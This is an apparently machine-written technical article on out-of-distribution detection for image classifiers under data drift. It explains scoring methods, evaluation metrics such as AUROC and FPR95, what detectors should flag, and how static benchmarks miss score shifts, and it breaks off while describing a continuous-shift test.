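# Out-of-distribution detection when data keep changing: how to test detectors and adapt them

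## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection recognises inputs that a trained machine-learning model should not handle. An image classifier that has learned ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign one of those ten labels to any picture, even one of a mountain or a blank frame from a broken camera. A detector runs beside the classifier and flags such inputs, so that the system can call a person, switch to a safe mode or give no answer. In-distribution (ID) inputs are those the model's builders meant it to handle, which for a classifier are inputs that belong to one of its classes. The usual examples of why detection matters come from driving and from medicine, where a classifier may assign a familiar diagnosis to a disease it has no class for.

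Research on out-of-distribution detection took its present form when Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a very simple detector, tested it on images, text and speech, and chose the measures that most later papers report. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish it from two related tasks, selective classification, in which a model abstains on hard inputs from its own distribution, and anomaly detection, which usually learns from normal samples without class labels.

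### Why a classifier is confident about things it has never met

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Write fᵢ(x) for the logit of class i on input x. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i | x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

These probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". The exponential also turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability, so a class whose logit is 4 higher than another's gets about 55 times the probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

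For a large family of networks, high confidence far from the training data can be proved. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) within each. For almost any input x, the scaled input αx eventually stays in one region as α grows, and each logit then changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes share exactly the same rate, the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit, and the top probability tends to 1. The theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, but the noise experiment shows that high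 confidence on nonsense occurs there too.

### Turning confidence into a score

A detector gives each input a score s(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. Under the more common convention, a higher score means the input looks more like ID data, so the detector accepts the input if s(x) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Engineers usually choose λ using only ID data, so that the detector accepts a high fraction of it, typically 95%. This is convenient because nobody has a representative sample of OOD data.

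Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability, s(x) = maxᵢ p(i | x), as the score. It works better than the noise experiment suggests because OOD inputs often get high probabilities, but ID inputs tend to get even higher ones, and a detector only needs the scores to differ.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead:

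s(x) = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

This score is the natural logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Energy itself has the opposite sign, so familiar inputs have low energy. A three-class classifier is enough to compare the two scores.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 5.02 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.42 | 1.86 |
| (1, −3, −4) | 0.98 | 1.02 |

In the first row, the exponentials are 148.41, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 152.13. The energy score is the logarithm of that sum, 5.02, and the largest softmax probability is 148.41 / 152.13 = 0.98. In the second row, the exponentials sum to 6.44, so the energy score is 1.86 and the largest softmax probability is 0.42. A detector with an energy score threshold of 3 accepts the first input and flags the second, as does one with a softmax threshold of 0.9.

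The two scores give different results on the third row, whose logits are those of the first row minus 4. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so its maximum stays at 0.98, while the energy score drops by 4 and the detector using it flags the input. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both of these quantities tend to be high on ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of the evidence. In their example, a photograph from the classifier's training domain and a picture of a house number got softmax maxima of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

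Both scores work from the logits. Other detectors look one layer earlier, at the feature vector φ(x) from which the network computes its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, argued that the output layer fits the labels too closely to show what is abnormal about an input. They computed the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class over the training data and a single covariance matrix C for all classes, which records how far features normally spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis score is minus the distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that spread:

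s(x) = −minᵢ (φ(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μᵢ)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations 2 and 1, and a class has its mean at the origin. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, but (2, 0) is one standard deviation away and scores −1, while (0, 2) is two standard deviations away and scores −4.

The formula models each class as a Gaussian cloud, with the same shape for every class. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, showed that in many networks the lengths of the feature vectors vary far more than this model allows. Any input with a short vector gets an ID-like score, whatever the image shows, which helps explain why detectors can mistake plain black images for ID. To correct this, they divide every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance.

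The nearest-neighbour score drops the Gaussian assumption altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, also scaled each feature vector to length 1, z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, and stored these vectors for the training set. The score of a new input is

s(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. They used k = 50 for a ten-class problem and k = 200 for a hundred-class one. The price is a stored library of training features, which the detector must search for every input.

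None of these scores directly measures whether an input is OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that uncertainty-based scores confuse being uncertain with being OOD, and that feature-based scores confuse being far from the training data with being OOD. For example, the logits (1, 1, 0) could come from an unknown animal, or from a blurred but valid picture that could pass for either of two known classes. The objection seems right, and it means that no threshold will eliminate every error. The scores are still useful because OOD inputs are often also uncertain or far from the training data, but how often this holds needs to be measured for each application.

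Among detectors that leave the trained network alone, the Mahalanobis family with scaled features was the strongest in several comparisons of 2025 and 2026. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 such detectors on eight image classifiers, and a member of that family missed the fewest OOD images on six of them. A second group uses vision-language models, which place images and phrases in a common space. There the detector compares an image with the names of the ID classes and with a list of "negative" labels for other things:

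s(x) = (similarity to ID names) / (similarity to ID names + similarity to negative labels)

Each term is a sum of exponentiated similarities. Detection depends heavily on the choice of negative labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for labels closely related to each ID class, and every vision-language model they tried detected more OOD images with those labels than with labels drawn from a dictionary.

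Which detector is strongest, however, depends on the network. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, applied 21 detectors to 56 networks with the same architecture and training images but different training recipes, and no detector was best on all 56.

### Two errors and how papers summarise them

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. Raising the threshold causes more false alarms and fewer misses, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

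AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, allows detectors to be compared without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. If three ID inputs score 6, 5 and 3 and two OOD inputs score 4 and 2, the ID input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%.

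FPR95 is the miss rate at the threshold where 95% of ID inputs pass, which makes the false-alarm rate 5%. It is a proportion of the OOD test inputs, so for a given threshold and n OOD inputs its standard error is at most 1/(2√n), or just under 2 percentage points for the 655 images of Rozumnyi and colleagues. AUROC and FPR95 can rank test sets differently. For one classifier, Rozumnyi and colleagues found two test sets on which the best AUROC differed by less than a point and the best FPR95 by almost 17, and the set with the higher AUROC had the worse FPR95. If a detector will run at one threshold, the error rates near that threshold matter more than an average over all thresholds.

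FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", but papers disagree on which class is positive. Lee, Liu, Sun and their colleagues all treat ID as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, treat OOD as positive and write their scores so that a high value means "more OOD". Read literally, their convention makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is a false-alarm rate. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, also treats OOD as positive, but sets its threshold where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), records both usages.

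The difference can be large. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores are normally distributed with mean −3 and standard deviation 2. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs lies at −1.64, and the detector misses 25% of OOD inputs. A threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs lies at 0.29, and the detector flags 61% of ID inputs. An author could report either figure as "FPR95" for the same detector. The AUROC is 91% in both cases, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score doesn't change any pairwise comparison. Comparing FPR95 across papers therefore requires knowing which class the 95% refers to.

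### Why most flags can be wrong

The false-alarm rate, miss rate, AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common OOD inputs are, because they describe ID and OOD inputs separately or in pairs. The person reviewing flagged inputs mostly wants to know the detector's precision, the share of those inputs that are really OOD, and this depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are.

Take 1,000 inputs, of which 990 are ID and 10 are OOD, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 36% miss rate. It flags on average 49.5 of the ID inputs and 6.4 of the OOD inputs. Of about 56 flags, then, 6.4 are right, or roughly one in nine. In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs, a the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate,

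precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a)

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.65% for half the flags to be right at the same miss rate. Even at the current rate, the detector reduces the OOD share among the inputs it accepts from 1% to about 0.4%. Whether that reduction justifies about fifty needless interruptions depends on how harmful a miss is compared with an interruption.

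*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports an example from another field, in which one detector ran on three pools of data. In two pools, its targets made up 100% and 82% of the items, and its precision averaged 0.955. In the third, they made up 10.5%, and precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that the formula above predicts from that pool's figures. Precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs must therefore be corrected for the real OOD share before it can be used to estimate precision in service.

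Some papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on how rare the positive class is. A detector that guesses at random scores roughly the positive class's share of the data, so papers need to report that share and which class is positive alongside the AUPR. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR with each class as the positive one.

### What can change after deployment

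Krumpl and colleagues describe the inputs that reach a deployed detector as a mixture:

P(x) = (1 − π) P_ID(x) + π P_OOD(x)

Most tests hold all three parts fixed, but each can change once the detector is in use. The valid inputs may start to look different, the kinds of OOD input may change, and the OOD share π may rise or fall. A change in π alone alters the detector's precision but not its two error rates.

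A semantic shift changes what the inputs show, most importantly by introducing a new class. A covariate shift changes how inputs look while their classes stay the same. For a classifier of cats and dogs, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives a fox as an example of semantic shift and a dog in a raincoat against a dark background as an example of covariate shift. With X the input and Y its label, a covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y | X), while a semantic shift changes P(Y | X). Zhang and colleagues still count an input with only a covariate shift as ID, though not every author agrees. The two shifts often occur together, as when an unknown animal appears in fog.

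The most settled terms for the timing of changes come from research on concept drift, the study of data streams whose distribution changes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) marks each drift by its start and end positions and calls the difference its width. An abrupt drift has width zero, as when an operator replaces a camera overnight. In a gradual drift, old and new conditions coexist for a while before the new one takes over, as when a fleet changes its cameras one vehicle at a time. In an incremental drift, a single condition keeps changing, as at dusk. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds recurrent drift, in which an earlier condition comes back, as night does. If an adaptive detector has forgotten the earlier condition, it must learn it again.

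Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*, gave a definition of drift in small steps. Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the distributions at successive times, and let d be a distance between distributions. The shift is continuous if

d(Dₜ, Dₜ₊₁) < ε for every t

for some small ε. They require this of the ID distribution and of the OOD distribution, each on its own. The definition sets no limit on π, so foreign inputs can become ten times as common overnight within a shift that counts as continuous.

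Small steps can add up, as Wu and colleagues point out, and the triangle inequality shows by how much. The direct distance between two distributions is never more than the length of a path through others, so

d(D₀, Dₖ) ≤ d(D₀, D₁) + d(D₁, D₂) + … + d(Dₖ₋₁, Dₖ) < kε

After k steps, the distribution is at most kε from where it started. A drift that always moves in the same direction may come close to this limit, while a recurrent drift may be back at distance zero. The argument requires a true metric, so it fails for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular measure of difference between distributions that does not obey the triangle inequality.

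One metric for the bound is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under two distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. If a fleet of 200 vehicles with equal traffic changes one camera per step, the distribution of its images shifts by at most 1/200, or 0.005, each time, so gradual drift, like incremental drift, can be continuous in this sense. Abrupt drift to very different images is continuous only if ε is too large to be useful.

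The bound also applies to a frozen detector, one whose network, score and threshold stay as they were at deployment. For such a detector, "the score falls below λ" is a fixed event, and its probability under the ID distribution is the false-alarm rate. If each step moves that distribution by less than ε in total variation, the rate after k steps differs from its starting value by less than kε. With ε = 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 5% at deployment, the bound guarantees only that the rate is below 35% after 30 steps. The same bound holds for the miss rate if each step moves the OOD distribution by less than ε. After 100 steps, neither bound excludes any value of the rate.

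## Deciding which changed inputs the detector should flag

To test a detector, we need to know whether it should flag each input, and people can disagree about this when the data drift. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs receives ten photographs of the same dog, the first clear and each later one foggier. The classifier labels the first six "dog" and the last four "cat", and the detector flags photographs 5 to 10.

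Researchers have judged such a detector against three targets. In new-class detection, it should flag only inputs from classes the classifier does not know, so it should never flag the dog, however thick the fog. In failure detection, it should flag every input the classifier gets wrong. In change detection, it should flag every input that differs enough from the training data. Let K be the set of known classes, y the true class, ŷ(x) the classifier's answer, d(x) a measure of how far x is from the training data, and δ the largest distance the tester tolerates. In this example, the fog in photograph 2 is thick enough to put it beyond δ.

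| Target | Flag x if | Photographs to flag | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-class detection | y is not in K | none | 6 | 0 |
| Failure detection | ŷ(x) ≠ y | 7 to 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Change detection | d(x) > δ | 2 to 10 | 0 | 3 |

The same ten decisions give a false-alarm rate of 60%, 33% or 0%, depending on how covariate-shifted images are counted. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some papers count all such images as ID, some count them all as OOD, and others divide them, for example by whether the model classifies them correctly. The three approaches mostly agree on images from new classes, since any class the classifier assigns to them is wrong.

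### The case for each target

The mainstream choice is to flag inputs from new classes. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that for most tasks "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels. The main argument is that a classifier should generalise. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that counting covariate-shifted images of known classes as OOD contradicts this aim, and Zhang and colleagues agree.

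Li and colleagues also argue that using a classifier's predictions to detect changed appearance works against its design, because designers choose network architectures and training images to keep predictions the same when only appearance changes. They found that training a ten-class image classifier to be uncertain about a set of outlier images made it better at detecting most new classes but reduced its accuracy on covariate-shifted images of known classes by more than 10%.

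The weakness of new-class detection is that a detector can accept the four wrong answers on photographs 7 to 10 and still get a perfect score.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes the main case for failure detection. The stated aim of most papers on OOD detection is to stop classifiers from failing silently, so Jaeger and colleagues argue that tests should measure how well detectors do this. "Outlier" labels are a poor substitute for measuring failures, because whether an input counts as an outlier under covariate shift is largely a matter of opinion.

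They recommend AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate among accepted inputs over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier gets one of four inputs wrong, and that input has the third-highest score. As the detector accepts the top one, two, three and then four inputs, the error rate is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which averages 0.146. If the wrong answer had the lowest score, the average would be 0.063. AURC is above zero even with this perfect ranking, so making the classifier more accurate also improves it. This is useful when a method alters the classifier, because any such change also alters which inputs count as failures.

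Jaeger and colleagues compared methods on six image collections, with corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. No published method beat the maximum softmax probability across the whole range. With one type of network, for example, the Mahalanobis score was slightly better when a house-number classifier was given images of everyday objects (AURC 0.049 against 0.053), but clearly worse on unfamiliar varieties of known classes (0.159 against 0.105). *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that covariate shift makes it much harder to separate a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones.

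Failure detection also has a drawback, because a classifier can be right by luck. If fog hides the dog completely, a two-class classifier may still guess "dog", and by this standard the detector should accept a photograph that shows only fog.

According to the 2021 survey, the argument for change detection is that covariate shift usually causes a large drop in performance, so a detector should reject the affected inputs. In a medical example, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks or colour charts, and counted photographs with either as OOD, although the lesions belonged to the same classes. Such marks make the classifier less accurate and are not recorded in the image's metadata, so only a detector that examines the image can find them. Change detection can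 also give early warning. In the fog example, a change detector should flag photograph 2, five photographs before the first wrong answer.

The difficulty is choosing δ. Anthony and colleagues specify which kinds of change count as OOD but set no numerical boundary, arguing that anyone who could draw one in advance would already have a perfect detector. The list of changes has to be detailed, because a detector can perform differently on variants of the same change. In one of their tests, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink.

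The right target depends on what happens after the detector flags an input. If a person takes over from the classifier, failure detection fits best. New-class detection suits a system that collects examples of unknown animals for later training, and change detection suits one that sends a technician to check the camera. A change detector may not need the classifier, since *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that a simple model of low-level image statistics could detect covariate shift almost perfectly.

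### What detectors respond to when only the class is new

Many detectors were designed to find new classes, but ordinary test sets cannot show whether they do, because the OOD photographs usually come from a different source and so also look different. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set that separates new classes from changes in appearance as far as possible. Their ID data is ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took the OOD images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection to which those classes belong, so that both sets were collected the same way.

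Yang and colleagues spent most of their effort removing doubtful classes. They excluded the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower category, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". They dropped all organisms because the category tree omits obvious relations, such as the one between "herbivore" and "cattle". They also removed classes that the classifier might reasonably assign to a known class. For instance, a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably an unusual example of a known class. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and six more removing mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

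They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the AUROC, in per cent. The second column shows results for OpenImage-O, an earlier set of new-class photographs from another source. ViM is a detector that combines features and logits.

| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
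| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 |

ViM beats the softmax baseline by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O but loses that lead on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beats the baseline by a full point. The baseline beats all the other detectors at failure detection. The Mahalanobis figures are for the original score, without the feature scaling that made it competitive in later comparisons.

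The largest logit beats the baseline at finding new classes and loses to it at finding failures, on the same images. Yang and colleagues explain this by splitting the new-class AUROC according to whether the classifier gets the ID image right. If a is the classifier's accuracy,

AUROC = a · P(correctly classified ID image outscores OOD image) + (1 − a) · P(misclassified ID image outscores OOD image)

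The first probability is 86.9% for the softmax baseline and 86.3% for the largest logit. The second is 54.7% for the baseline and 61.8% for the largest logit. The largest logit's whole advantage therefore comes from giving higher scores to images that the classifier gets wrong, which improves its results on new-class detection but worsens them on failure detection.

The detectors were also highly sensitive to changes in appearance. When Yang and colleagues compared sketches of known objects with ImageNet-OOD photographs of unknown objects, every detector had an AUROC below 50%, from 46.4% for the softmax baseline down to 26.3% for the nearest-neighbour score. This means that each detector usually scored a sketch as more out-of-distribution than a photograph.

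Even zooming in on an image can greatly change a detector's score. One photograph of an ostrich had a higher ViM score than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the classifier still labeled it correctly with 98% confidence, but its ViM score was higher than only 61.6% of those images. They also tested detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned no distribution. These detectors tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, so part of the response to covariate shift does not come from training.

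### Grading images by degree of shift

In the fog example, each photograph differs only slightly from the one before, so any boundary between "normal" and "changed" looks arbitrary. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, after the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that new classes raise the same problem, since an unfamiliar subspecies of a known animal is barely new. They therefore graded test images by how far each had shifted.

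They measured the two shifts separately using CLIP, a vision-language model. They wrote descriptions that differed only in the object or only in the style, and used them to learn a rotation of CLIP's feature vectors that puts object information in one half of the vector and style information in the other. CLIP maps images and texts into the same space, so the rotation also works on images. An image's semantic shift is the distance from its object half to that of a near neighbour in ImageNet-1K, and its covariate shift is the corresponding distance for the style half. The separation worked fairly well. CLIP correctly classified 67% of ImageNet-1K test images from the object half alone, compared with 70% from the full vector and 7% from the style half.

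Long and colleagues divided ImageNet-21K into 64 groups, using eight levels of each shift. Some groups were too small to use. They tested eight detectors with each remaining group as the OOD data. They measured a detector's sensitivity as the slope of a straight line fitted to its AUROC across the levels, in points per level.

| Detector | Sensitivity to semantic shift | Sensitivity to covariate shift |
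|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 6.64 | 2.18 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 5.59 | 1.95 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | 1.98 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The line for the nearest-neighbour score rises by about 46 points from the lowest semantic level to the highest. GradNorm and RankFeat hardly respond to semantic shift. GradNorm scores an input by the size of the network's gradients, and RankFeat removes the dominant component of the features.

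For most detectors, more covariate shift made the new classes in ImageNet-21K harder to detect. Long and colleagues then generated images in 51 styles, including papercut and stained glass, and on these many detectors did better as the shift increased. The Mahalanobis score, for example, gained 2.91 points per covariate level. They suggest that a moderate change of style hides the object, while an extreme one makes the image itself look unfamiliar. If that is right, an unknown animal could become harder to detect as fog thickens, and then easier.

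These results probably conflict less than they seem to with those of Yang and colleagues, who found detectors more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. ImageNet-21K contains few extreme styles, whereas Yang and colleagues used sketches, cartoons and corrupted images. The levels of covariate and semantic shift are also not on a common scale, so the two columns of the table do not show which shift matters more.

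Grading also doesn't remove the need to choose a target. Long and colleagues prefer detectors with high semantic and low covariate sensitivity, which suits the detection of new classes. Someone who wanted to detect fog would prefer high covariate sensitivity.

### When the list of known classes grows

An OOD class may later become ID. Suppose the builders of the cat-and-dog classifier add a fox class on 1 March. The detector should flag a photograph of a fox in February, but flagging the same photograph in March would be a false alarm.

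Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, tested detectors in this situation. They split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into 5, 10 or 20 groups and trained a network on one group after another. At each stage, the classes learned so far counted as ID and all later ones as OOD. Networks trained this way tend to forget earlier classes, so the benchmark covers 15 methods for limiting forgetting, each with 14 detectors. Further variants that also change the training bring the total to more than 450 combinations.

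Forgetting hurt detection as well as classification. When the network retrained at every stage on all the data so far, the softmax baseline's AUROC was about 74% for any number of groups. With simple replay, which stores 2,000 old images and mixes them into later training, the AUROC was 67% for 5 groups and 64% for 20.

However, better classification did not guarantee better detection. With ten groups, a method that adds new parts to the network for each group averaged 60% accuracy, while one that keeps the new network's outputs close to the old network's averaged 46%. But with the softmax baseline, the first method's AUROC was 58% and the second's was 61%.

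Simple scores computed from the logits were the most reliable across learning methods. The Mahalanobis score did much worse in almost all cases, probably because it relies on stored class means, which go out of date when further training changes the features. It did best with a learning method that classifies inputs by the nearest class mean.

The benchmark leaves out covariate shift, and its new classes arrive in equal groups at known times. Its averages also combine very different tasks. With ten groups, the network has been trained on 10 classes after the first stage and must flag inputs from the other 90. After the ninth stage, only 10 classes are left to flag. A tester should therefore report results for each stage separately.

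In failure detection, the inputs that the detector should flag can change even within old classes. If learning about foxes makes the classifier misclassify some dogs it used to classify correctly, the detector should start flagging those dogs, whereas in new-class detection it should still accept them.

### Writing the target down

Jaeger and colleagues ask researchers to define the use case clearly and choose an evaluation that reflects it. For a test under drift, this suggests writing down a procedure, before computing any scores, that assigns "flag", "accept" or "exclude" to every test input based on its content, its true class, its date and, for failure detection, the classifier's answer. The procedure should specify the network's version and known classes on each date, and cover known classes whose appearance has changed and inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For the foggy dog, it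 might read: "Until 1 March, using version 4, whose known classes are cats and dogs, flag every photograph that the classifier gets wrong and accept the rest. Exclude photographs in which two people cannot make out an animal." If the network adapts during the test, the procedure must also specify whether to count the original network's errors or the current one's.

Results from Yang and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They set ViM's threshold so that it flagged 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images. It then also flagged 22% of the correctly classified images in ordinary ImageNet-1K and 85% of those in ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs with corruptions such as blur and noise.

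Suppose a buyer requires a detector to flag at least 75% of each kind of image it should flag, and at most 25% of each kind it should accept. ViM flags 85% of the corrupted images, so it passes under change detection, where they should be flagged. It fails under new-class detection and failure detection, where they should be accepted because they show known classes and the classifier labels them correctly. If the buyer leaves the corrupted images out of the test, ViM passes under all three targets.

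## Checking what a static benchmark score leaves out

A static benchmark tests a detector on fixed sets of ID and OOD inputs. The result may describe the detector poorly once conditions change, even if everyone agrees on which inputs it should flag. Suppose, for example, that ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, written N(2, 1), and that OOD scores follow N(0, 1). A threshold of 0.355 accepts 95% of ID inputs but also 36% of OOD inputs, which is the miss rate. The AUROC is 92%.

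After deployment the scores move by 1, while the threshold stays at 0.355. In the table, "reset FPR95" is the miss rate a tester would report after choosing a new threshold that accepts 95% of the current ID inputs.

| Movement of the scores | AUROC | Reset FPR95 | False-alarm rate at 0.355 | Miss rate at 0.355 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 36% | 5% | 36% |
| Both down by 1 | 92% | 36% | 26% | 9% |
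| Both up by 1 | 92% | 36% | 0.4% | 74% |
| Only ID down by 1 | 76% | 74% | 26% | 36% |
| Only OOD up by 1 | 76% | 74% | 5% | 74% |

When both distributions move down, the detector flags five times as many valid inputs as before. When both move up, it accepts about three-quarters of OOD inputs. AUROC and the reset FPR95 stay the same in both cases. The formulas explain this. Let μ_ID and μ_OOD be the two means, λ the frozen threshold and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Then

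AUROC = Φ((μ_ID − μ_OOD) / √2)

reset FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − (μ_ID − μ_OOD))

false-alarm rate = Φ(λ − μ_ID)

miss rate = Φ(μ_OOD − λ)

AUROC and the reset FPR95 depend only on the gap between the means, so they stay the same when both distributions shift by the same amount. A frozen detector's error rates do change, because they depend on where each mean lies relative to λ. Other changes that preserve the order of the scores have the same effect. If a new camera halved every score, the AUROC would still be 92%, but the frozen detector's false-alarm rate would double to 10%.

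A fall in ID scores and a rise in OOD scores can also produce identical AUROC and FPR95 figures. But the fall gives users too many false alarms, while the rise makes the detector accept twice as many OOD inputs. The FPR95 of 74%, calculated with a reset threshold, overstates the miss rate of a frozen detector whose ID scores have fallen, because that detector still misses only 36% of OOD inputs.

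A static benchmark score can mislead when the detector's scores for ID or OOD data shift, or when the gap between them shrinks. Repeating the test under the new conditions will show whether the gap has shrunk. But if the tester reports only AUROC and FPR95, the repeated test won't show that both sets of scores have shifted together.

### Known classes that look different

Most benchmarks take their in-distribution (ID) test images from the same source as the training images. Full-spectrum detection adds covariate-shifted images of the known classes and counts them as ID, so if dogs are a known class, a detector scores lower when it flags a sketch of a dog as out-of-distribution.

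Zhang and colleagues ran full-spectrum tests on ImageNet-1K. They combined 45,000 ordinary test images with 50,000 shifted ones: corrupted photographs, artistic renditions such as cartoons and tattoos, and photographs from a later collection of the same classes. The OOD images were the same as in the standard test. On "near-OOD" sets, which are the hardest to detect, the AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points. The softmax baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes, fell the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

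These figures understate the problem, because nearly half the ID images are still ordinary ones. The AUROC of a pooled ID set is the weighted average of the AUROCs of its parts, so

60.8% = (45/95) × 76.0% + (50/95) × AUROC on shifted images

which gives about 47% for the softmax baseline on the shifted images alone. In other words, a shifted image of a known class usually scored slightly lower than an image of an unknown class. The same calculation gives about 60% for MOS.

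Those low scores are errors in new-class detection, but most of them are appropriate in failure detection because the classifier gets most of the shifted images wrong. Its accuracy fell from 76% on ordinary images to 54% on the pooled set, which implies about 35% on the shifted images.

Training on more varied images reduced the drop in performance. AugMix, a training method that mixes each image with altered copies of itself, raised the full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC of the SHE detector from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in the benchmark. SHE compares an input's features with a stored template for each class. But AugMix made no difference to SHE on easier OOD sets.

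The drop is even larger on simple images. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* starts from a classic benchmark whose ID images are handwritten digits from MNIST. A network's first layer turns an image into several maps of simple patterns such as edges. The paper's low-level score uses only the mean and standard deviation of each map, which reflect contrast and texture but not the positions of the strokes. This score had an AUROC of 99.8% on near-OOD sets and almost 100% on more distant ones. A detector can therefore get a nearly perfect result on this benchmark without recognising the digits.

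Adding postal digits and photographs of house numbers to the ID set lowered the energy score's AUROC from 99.7% to 25.5% when images of letters were the OOD data. The letters look much like the original digits and have a similar plain background, while the house numbers do not. The energy score therefore usually ranked a letter as more in-distribution than a digit, even though the letters were the new classes it was supposed to detect.

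Both of these tests add fixed sets of shifted images. Wu and colleagues instead changed the ID data over time and kept the OOD data constant, in a supplementary test for their work on adapting to continuous shift. They trained a classifier on clean photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection, then tested it on clean OOD images and on ID images with fog, frost, poor contrast and other corruptions, whose severity rose and fell in steps.

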